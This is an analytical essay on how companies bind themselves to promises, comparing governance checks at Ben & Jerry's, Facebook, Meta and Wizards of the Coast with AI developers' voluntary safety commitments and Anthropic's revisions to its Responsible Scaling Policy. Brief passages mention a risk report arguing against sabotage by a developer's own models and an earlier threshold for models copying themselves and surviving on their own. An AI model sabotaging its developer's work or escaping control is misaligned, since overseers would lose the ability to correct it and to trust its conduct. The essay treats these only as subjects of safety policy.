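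By late October 2026 the founders were exploring a sale to the employees. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale, as Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports. Ben & Jerry's still campaigns, and Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026) lists recent stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and a post criticising the Trump administration. Magnum may well allow this campaigning for years, because customers expect it. But the founders had negotiated for a board that could insist on campaigning when the owner objected, and in practice they no longer have such a board.

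### Facebook's user votes, 2009–12

Facebook once gave all its users a check on the company. In February 2009 it changed its terms of use, and many people thought it was claiming permanent rights over whatever they posted. After protests, it withdrew the change and wrote new terms that promised users a vote on future changes. If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change, Facebook would hold a vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

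About 665,000 people voted on Facebook's new terms in April 2009, when the company had some 200 million users and needed 60 million votes for a binding result. Most voters supported the new terms, so the shortfall made no difference. In June 2012, about 342,000 people voted, and 87% wanted to keep the existing policies. Facebook adopted the new ones anyway, which its rules allowed because turnout was too low.

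Facebook then proposed to abolish the user votes. In the last one, in December 2012, 589,141 of the 668,872 voters (88%) opposed the package of changes that included abolition. The result would have bound Facebook only if roughly 300 million users had voted, and turnout was below 0.07% of about a billion users. Facebook ended the system and offered users other ways to comment and ask questions.

This check was broad on paper, covering Facebook's main governing documents, including the voting rule itself. Facebook followed that rule and still abandoned its promise against the wishes of nearly nine in ten voters. The company could almost count on the threshold to free it from the result of a vote. The threshold also became harder to meet as Facebook grew, because the number of votes needed rose fivefold while the number of voters hardly changed. A binding vote by a few hundred randomly chosen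 users would have been a far more serious check.

### Meta's Oversight Board, from 2019

Facebook, now called Meta, made its next attempt in 2019, when it created a trust in Delaware and irrevocably committed $130 million to it. The trust pays for the Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and others who review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta helped choose the board's first members but cannot dismiss them, and it can change the board's charter only if the trustees and the board agree.

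Under the charter, Meta must comply with the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down, unless doing so could break the law. Meta only has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations. A ruling may apply only to the post in question, because Meta decides whether it is feasible to treat identical posts the same way. The board takes up several dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals. It has no binding power over how Meta ranks posts in users' feeds, which probably affects what people see more than any single ruling does.

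In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company should take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took down the video but declined the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

Meta appears to have carried out the board's binding rulings consistently. By the board's count, Meta has also implemented, or made progress on, about three-quarters of the more than 300 recommendations the board issued in its first five years. That is better than many critics expected, but the figure includes partial and unfinished changes, and a small clarification of the rules counts as much as a major reform. Meta also controls much of the evidence. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven, including questions about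 how its design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people. It did not ask the board first. In April the board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure. But Meta had broken no promise, because the charter lets it write its own policies. The board could still overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, but it would now judge them against Meta's new rules.

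The board has some security because Meta cannot take back the money it has put into the trust, so it could not close the board overnight after an awkward ruling. But the board spends tens of millions of dollars a year, and the trust needs topping up, as it did in 2022, when Meta added $150 million. Each time the money runs low, the board depends on the company it is meant to check, and its members know this when they decide how strongly to challenge Meta.

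### The Open Game License, 2000–23

In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, released the role-playing game's core rules under the Open Game License. The license let anyone publish compatible adventures and rulebooks without paying. Wizards wanted other firms to produce material that would make its own game more popular, and hundreds did. The license gave them a limited check on Wizards, which could no longer use its copyright in those rules to decide who published what.

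The licence included the word "perpetual" but not "irrevocable". It let people use any "authorized" version, without specifying whether Wizards could withdraw authorisation from an old one. Wizards had told publishers that they could keep using an earlier version if they disliked a later one, and publishers relied on this for more than twenty years.

In January 2023 the news site Gizmodo reported on a leaked draft of a new licence. In the draft, Wizards declared the old version no longer authorised, demanded a royalty of up to 25% on a publisher's revenue above $750,000 a year, and gave itself broad rights to use what other people had written. The game was by then far more valuable than it had been in 2000, so Wizards had much more to gain from taking back control.

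Fans quickly cancelled subscriptions to Wizards' online service. Paizo, the publisher of the rival game *Pathfinder*, said it would fight the change in court if necessary and began work on an irrevocable licence that no games company would own. More than 1,500 publishers backed the new licence. Wizards dropped the royalties but still wanted to withdraw the old licence, and asked players what they thought. Of the more than 15,000 who responded, 89% were dissatisfied with the planned withdrawal.

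On 27 January Wizards backed down, leaving the old licence in place and releasing the current core rules, about 400 pages, under a Creative Commons licence. Creative Commons is a non-profit that writes standard copyright licences, so Wizards cannot edit this one. The licence is also expressly irrevocable. Users who break its terms can lose the right to use the material, but Wizards cannot withdraw that right from anyone else. Wizards can stop distributing the rules, but people who already have them can go on copying and selling them.

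No court decided whether Wizards could have withdrawn the old licence. The publishers had a reasonable argument that it could not, but small firms could hardly base their plans for the next few years on the outcome of a lawsuit against Hasbro. The new licence largely removed that uncertainty.

### What the companies could not take back

In general, what these companies had given away permanently lasted better than anything they could still redefine. The Creative Commons licence is the clearest example, and Meta's trust is another, at least for the money already in it. Facebook's voters had received nothing they could keep, and they lost their vote when the company followed its own rules. Ben & Jerry's foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, according to the plaintiffs' brief, and could spend it regardless of what the owner later thought, but its future payments were at risk.

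The most durable transfer in the Ben & Jerry's dispute worked against the board. Once Unilever had sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Zinger, a settlement between Unilever and the board could not easily take it back from him. A company can use an irrevocable transfer to escape a check as well as to create one, so a board meant to control such decisions needs the power to stop a sale before it closes.

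The Open Game License is a partial exception, because it survived even though Wizards had a plausible argument that it could withdraw the license. Customers and publishers protected it by threatening to leave, and they had alternatives. The loss of future trust, R in the earlier reneging inequality, was large and immediate. Facebook's users were just as opposed to losing their votes, but few left because their friends were on Facebook. An AI developer's customers are probably in between. They can switch to a rival's model fairly easily, but they may not want to if the rival is no safer or the broken promise mainly protected other people.

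In three of the four cases, the check's narrow scope helped the company get around it. Meta had to obey rulings only on posts, so it changed the policies instead. Magnum could not remove directors, so it made them ineligible. In 2008, Wizards put the rules for a new edition of its game under a more restrictive licence, and Paizo used the old rules to build *Pathfinder*. Wizards could do the same with future editions despite the Creative Commons release, although it chose to release its next set of core rules under Creative Commons in 2025. Facebook's votes had a broad scope, but the turnout threshold made them useless.

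An AI developer could get around a narrow check in a similar way. If an outside board can veto the public release of a new model, the developer might use the model internally, offer it to a few large customers, or call it an update to an old one. The promise should therefore describe the result it is meant to prevent, whatever the company calls it. Magnum would have found this wording much harder to get around than a ban on "removal": "No director leaves office before the end of a term without the other directors' consent, and no later rule can shorten that term." Somebody outside the company also needs the power to decide whether a new tactic breaks the promise.

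A more basic limit on irrevocable transfer is that a developer can only transfer things that exist. It can put money into a trust or give outsiders voting shares, but it can't hand over its good judgement about a model it will build in three years. It also has to be careful about what it makes irrevocable. Rules for a fantasy game do little harm if the wrong person uses them, but a developer that published a dangerous model under a permanent licence could never get it back.

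The right to sue may be the most useful thing a developer can give an outside overseer, and Ben & Jerry's board mostly lacked it. A developer could give a named outside body the right to sue to enforce a safety promise, pay the body's legal costs in advance, and agree that only the body can waive that right. The developer would still run its business and could still break the promise, but a party it doesn't control could now take it to court.

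## What became of the safety promises AI developers made?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test new models for dangers before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

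In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if the researchers found one of its own documents, from before the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator required. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

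The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied a lot between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
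| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of those got full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result. The bottom score is uncertain because the study reports 23% in its results and 17% in its summary. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks for security in one place and zero in the other. Even on the higher figure, ten of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting their model weights.

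All sixteen developers reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no proof. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to publish how. A point is fairly weak evidence too, since it usually rests on the company's own account. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety charity, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

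The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the promises better. If so, some of the high scores came from promises that required little change.

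### The Seoul frameworks

In the next big round of promises, made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks for severe risks by the following summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text also had an escape clause, which said the companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly.

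According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, nine of the sixteen developers had a framework around the time of the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had a draft, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that METR counted. The deadline seems to have helped, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all released frameworks around the Paris summit, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

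Some companies caught up later. Nvidia, which had joined after Seoul, was missing from METR's list but had a framework by March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December METR listed xAI's framework without calling it a draft. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which had given Mistral its lowest grade, also urged it to publish a full framework. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that businesses using its openly available models can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral missed a deadline it had accepted.

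METR counted published documents, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was stricter and also judged what they contained. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reprints the Midas Project's finding that ten of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

The frameworks scored poorly on content. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 51%, so the companies could have done much better by adopting each other's practices. Many said that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, or would take it "as appropriate",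 often without specifying who would decide, so they could keep these commitments without taking the step.

Some of the firmer promises have since weakened. Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. The institute campaigns for tougher limits on AI, and Axios notes that several members of its grading panel share its worries. But Stelling and colleagues, who work on risk management, had already found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their commitments only if they publicly explained why, so a revision without public reasons breaks the Seoul promise as well.

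### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for keeping human control over AI systems far more capable than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is processing power, mostly on specialised chips, and AI researchers can do little without it.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). A few days later, a second Fortune article (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received the promised compute. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately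 respond to Quartz's request for comment.

OpenAI appears to have broken its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but the promise's wording makes that hard to prove. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secured compute came to 100 units a year. The team was then due 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second. Reports that the team's budget never came close to 20% would prove a breach on the first reading but not on the second, which required only 5% a year.

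OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. The four years do not end until July 2027, and only OpenAI knows how much compute it had secured. The sources' account is still the best evidence available, and a team that has to plead for chips does not have a guaranteed supply. But to show a breach, an outsider would need OpenAI's records and agreement on what the pledge meant.

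### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Employees had been protesting against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would continue other work with the military.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after nearly seven years, and cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts. He thinks Google had begun to turn back towards national security work by 2021, when it took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with Israel. Google later fired employees who protested against the contract. Google has said Nimbus is not meant for military work involving weapons or intelligence, so it did not clearly break the pledge.

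Google at least made the change in public and gave reasons. Those reasons are not very strong by Justice Blackmun's test in the Port Authority case, since Google's rivals were already seeking Pentagon contracts in 2018. Google could argue more plausibly that nobody in 2018 expected a major war in Europe. It had also received most of the pledge's benefits by the time it made the change, since the pledge had helped to calm its staff in 2018. The Future of Life Institute found that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use.

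### Testing before release and reporting on time

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the country's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The summit's published statement did not specify when the first test should happen or how much access the testers should have. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute test models before release, so at least part of the promise seems to have been kept late.

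Even full access would not have given the institute the power to stop a release. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, called such tests meaningless without that power.

Safety reports have caused similar disputes. The companies that signed the White House promises agreed to publish a report on every significant new public release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Critics accused it of breaking its word. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. That answer was at least arguable, because the promise had no deadline and did not define a release. But people were already using the model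 during those three weeks, when a safety report would have been most useful to them.

### Why some promises cannot be judged

| Outcome | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Seoul: publish a framework by the Paris summit | Nine of the sixteen original signatories did |
| Kept late | The same promise | xAI had only a draft at first, and Nvidia seems to have been a few weeks late |
| Arguably kept late | White House: report on new models | Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro followed three weeks after release |
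| Reworded | Pledges to pause without adequate safeguards | Four leading developers weakened or dropped theirs |
| Dropped openly | Google: no AI for weapons | Google removed it in February 2025 |
| Impossible to judge | OpenAI: 20% of compute for superalignment | Sources say the team never got it, but the terms are unclear |
| Impossible to judge | Bletchley: testing before release | Three of four developers had not given access by April 2024, but no date applied |

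Z.ai simply broke its promise, so none of these labels fit it. It accepted a fixed deadline for a framework and still had none sixteen months after it passed. Anyone can see this because the promise named a document and a date.

The Bletchley promise had no deadline, so a developer that had not yet complied could always claim it was about to. OpenAI's pledge specified a percentage and a period, but the percentage was of a secret number, and a quantity helps only if someone outside the company can measure it. OpenAI could have promised the team a stated number of chip-hours every quarter and let an outside accountant publish the total. If the team later needed fewer chips, OpenAI could have changed the figure openly and explained why.

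Some promises also need someone with the authority to decide whether they have been kept. METR and the Midas Project reached different verdicts on Meta's framework, and neither had the authority to decide whether Meta had done enough. The Seoul text required that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it left the assessment to the companies. If nobody can determine whether a promise has been broken, the chance that an outsider sees the breach (p in the reneging inequality) is close to zero.

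### What the voluntary promises achieved

These promises had some value. No AI developer had a published safety framework before September 2023, and twelve had one by March 2025. Wildeford argues that voluntary promises are a normal stage on the way to regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before American regulators required such practices, and the early experience showed which rules were workable.

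AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises and quite quickly became requirements. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must supply one to regulators. Legislators could copy what several companies were already doing. Voluntary promises can continue alongside the law, and Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with SB 53. Courts may also consider industry practice when they decide whether a company was negligent, so skipping a precaution that began as a voluntary promise could count against a developer.

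A developer that breaks a promise can also lose staff. OpenAI lost Leike and Sutskever, and a former employee quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left in the few months to August 2024. Nobody has shown that breaking the compute pledge caused these departures, although Leike's complaint about priorities suggests that it may have contributed. Such losses matter to a company that competes for a small pool of researchers.

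But these consequences have not led any developer to restore a promise. OpenAI disbanded its team and Google kept its new policy. The people who relied on the AI promises were mostly employees, officials and the general public. Unlike the publishers who relied on Wizards' game licence, they had little business to withdraw. An employee could resign, but resigning removed one of the people best placed to notice the next breach.

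## Should a developer bind itself when its rivals do not?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that one company's restraint does little good if the others carry on. Anthropic keeps every version of the policy online with a list of changes, so anyone can see how the promise weakened and compare the changes with Anthropic's argument for them.

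### From "extreme emergency" to version 3.0

Anthropic built the policy out of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must not proceed until certain safeguards are in place. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, described a hypothetical model that could give someone with a college education, six months and $50,000 a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release the model only if determined users could not get such advice out of it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can all accept a promise like this, because it requires little of the developer until the capability appears.

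In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety standard its models required. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, trace through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic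 would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The new condition was much easier to meet, because most competitive industries have a careless competitor even when no disaster is looming.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is stricter than Anthropic's second version, which let Anthropic act on a forecast of what a rival would do. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and being safer than the least careful developer requires very little if that developer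 has no safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the old structure.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | It promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against state hackers | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
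| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Protections already in place | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later models | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

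Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains an appendix on competitors that describes the two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic will also delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay.

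These cases are easier because a company with a long lead has time to wait, and a company whose rivals are all careful is less likely to lose its place by being careful too. A close race in which at least one developer is careless is harder, and it is probably also the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a delay in that situation but does not promise one.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026 but did not restore the promise to pause. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. In July it narrowed the guarantee of an unredacted report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but also required itself to disclose every redaction.

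### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it made its original promises, and he led the work on version 3.0. Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research or influence the industry. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

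This argument is stronger when the pause would be longer. A developer with a three-month lead can wait two months and still be ahead, but one that has promised a level of security nobody knows how to achieve may have to wait for years. Karnofsky says the highest level in the RAND Corporation's guidelines is not currently possible. The argument is weaker for security measures that a company could complete quickly. In 2024 Karnofsky himself pointed out that poor security helps reckless rivals, because they can steal the model and run it with few precautions.

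Anthropic also says that it knew too little when it wrote its old rules. In 2023 it treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later it decided that the abilities it had in mind did not call for them. In October 2024 it introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It had rewritten that threshold four times by July 2026, and it admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Precise rules also led to trivial breaches, some of which Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page. In 2024, for example, it finished a set of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. That is a large extension for a three-day delay, although Anthropic also argued that rushing made the tests worse.

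The last argument is that a company has an incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would force an expensive pause. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. A supporter could say that Anthropic removed a rule that was distorting its judgement, and a critic could say that it removed the rule just before the rule began to constrain it. Both could be right. But the incentive exists because the company that would pay for the pause also interprets the tests, so an outside judge would have dealt with the problem while keeping the threshold.

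Underneath these arguments is the old choice between rules and discretion. A rule protects against the developer's later temptation, whereas discretion protects against its earlier ignorance. Let t be the chance that a developer free to choose releases a model it should have held back, and H the harm that follows. Let w be the chance that a rule holds back a model that was fit for release, and C the cost of that needless delay. Finally, let f be the share of the harm that the developer's restraint actually prevents, given what its rivals will do. The rule is the better choice when

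f × t × H > w × C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that t is 0.05, w is 0.5 and C is 100. If f is 1, the rule is worth having whenever H exceeds 1,000, so even a clumsy rule makes sense if the disaster is large enough. If a rival will release much the same model a month later, f might be only 0.1, and H has to exceed 10,000. Anthropic is in effect claiming that f is small. Williams and Freund argue that a real pause would have shown governments and other companies that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have spurred them to act, which would make f larger than it looks.

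### The case against

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly scolded a critic who complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, and that he hadn't promised they would never move.

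According to Habryka, the policy gave Anthropic's staff a respectable answer when friends asked why they were helping to build dangerous technology, and it quieted people who might have opposed the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks Anthropic must have known that many people saw the promise as firm. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the company, agree that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

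Neither critic thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word. They argue that breaking a promise should have consequences even when it is the right decision, because otherwise no one can rely on the next promise. In the reneging inequality, they want to keep R, the loss of future trust, above zero. Mowshowitz also expects the reversal to make agreements between developers and governments harder to reach.

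The argument was still going in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included version 3.0 in a list of its disappointing decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of decisions that had been costly to the company, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions reflect well on Anthropic's conduct, but Calvin was asking about a promise that would limit what the company could do in future.

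Anthropic's defenders can correctly say that the company followed its own policy, which always allowed for revision and contained an escape clause. Facebook also followed its own rules when it ended its users' votes. But a promise includes what the promisor's representatives tell people it means, and Anthropic's employees had presented the policy as binding. Their doing so was worse because Anthropic was probably right that it could not keep the old policy in a close race.

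Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use the escape clause, or openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the last, because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding very little risk even when it was adding a lot. They valued the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and feared that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without adopting the new reporting.

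This is a fair assessment of those three options, but Anthropic had others. It could have kept the promise and its escape clause, and let an outside body decide when the clause applied.

The reporting has at least produced documents that can be examined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its case against sabotage by its own models as numbered claims, followed by the ways each could be wrong. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal for testing its own safeguards nearly three months early. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it, but Anthropic itself judged that it had succeeded.

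### A delay that nobody could have demanded

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

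The delay weakens the claim that commercial pressure prevents a developer from slowing down alone. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can have many causes. But six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause in the old policy, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a company could survive a year's wait.

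The delay was also at Anthropic's discretion. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of its policy earlier that month. But Amodei called the delay proactive, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic had started training in November as planned, an outsider would have struggled to name a promise it had broken. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress.

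Amodei also asked for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would bind every developer to roughly the rule that Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier. His request is consistent with the argument for version 3.0 and suggests that Anthropic's objection was to being bound alone.

### When "I will if you will" works

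A conditional commitment is meant to solve that problem. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to delay a risky model or rush it out. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B delays, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and get 1, although each would get 3 if both delayed. An unconditional promise to delay doesn't help A, because B will still rush and A will get 0.

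Now suppose A binds itself to delay if B delays and to rush if B rushes. B can no longer get 4 and has to choose between 3 and 1, so it delays. This works only if A is bound, because once B is delaying, A could gain by rushing. If each developer promises to delay only once the other has begun to, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. They can avoid this by signing a joint promise that takes effect for both on a fixed date.

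A must also be able to see what B is doing. Let p again be the chance that a breach comes to light, this time early enough for A to respond by rushing too. If B cheats, it expects

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p.

For that to be less than the 3 B gets by keeping its word, p must be above one third. If rushing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, B would expect 10 − 9p from cheating, and p would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. So a more valuable lead requires better inspection. Developers can easily see each other's public releases, but by then it may be too late to respond. Training runs and internal use are much harder to see from outside. A may also wrongly conclude that B is cheating and end a bargain that both were keeping.

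A company can also look responsible without ever slowing down, by promising to slow down only if an unlikely condition is met. Anthropic's condition about careful competitors covers every developer that has a highly capable model or will soon have one. If there were five such rivals and each had a 90% chance of meeting the condition, independently of the others, the chance that all five did would be 59%. Anthropic also requires strong evidence and weighs that evidence itself. If every developer adopted a similar clause, each could truthfully cite the others as its reason for carrying on.

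Outsiders can tell the difference partly by watching what a company does to bring about the condition. A developer that wants its rivals to join can state exactly what evidence would satisfy it, let inspectors in before anyone else does, and lobby hard for a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument required. Anthropic has since planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei has also described the law he wants in some detail.

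### A race in which cheats pay

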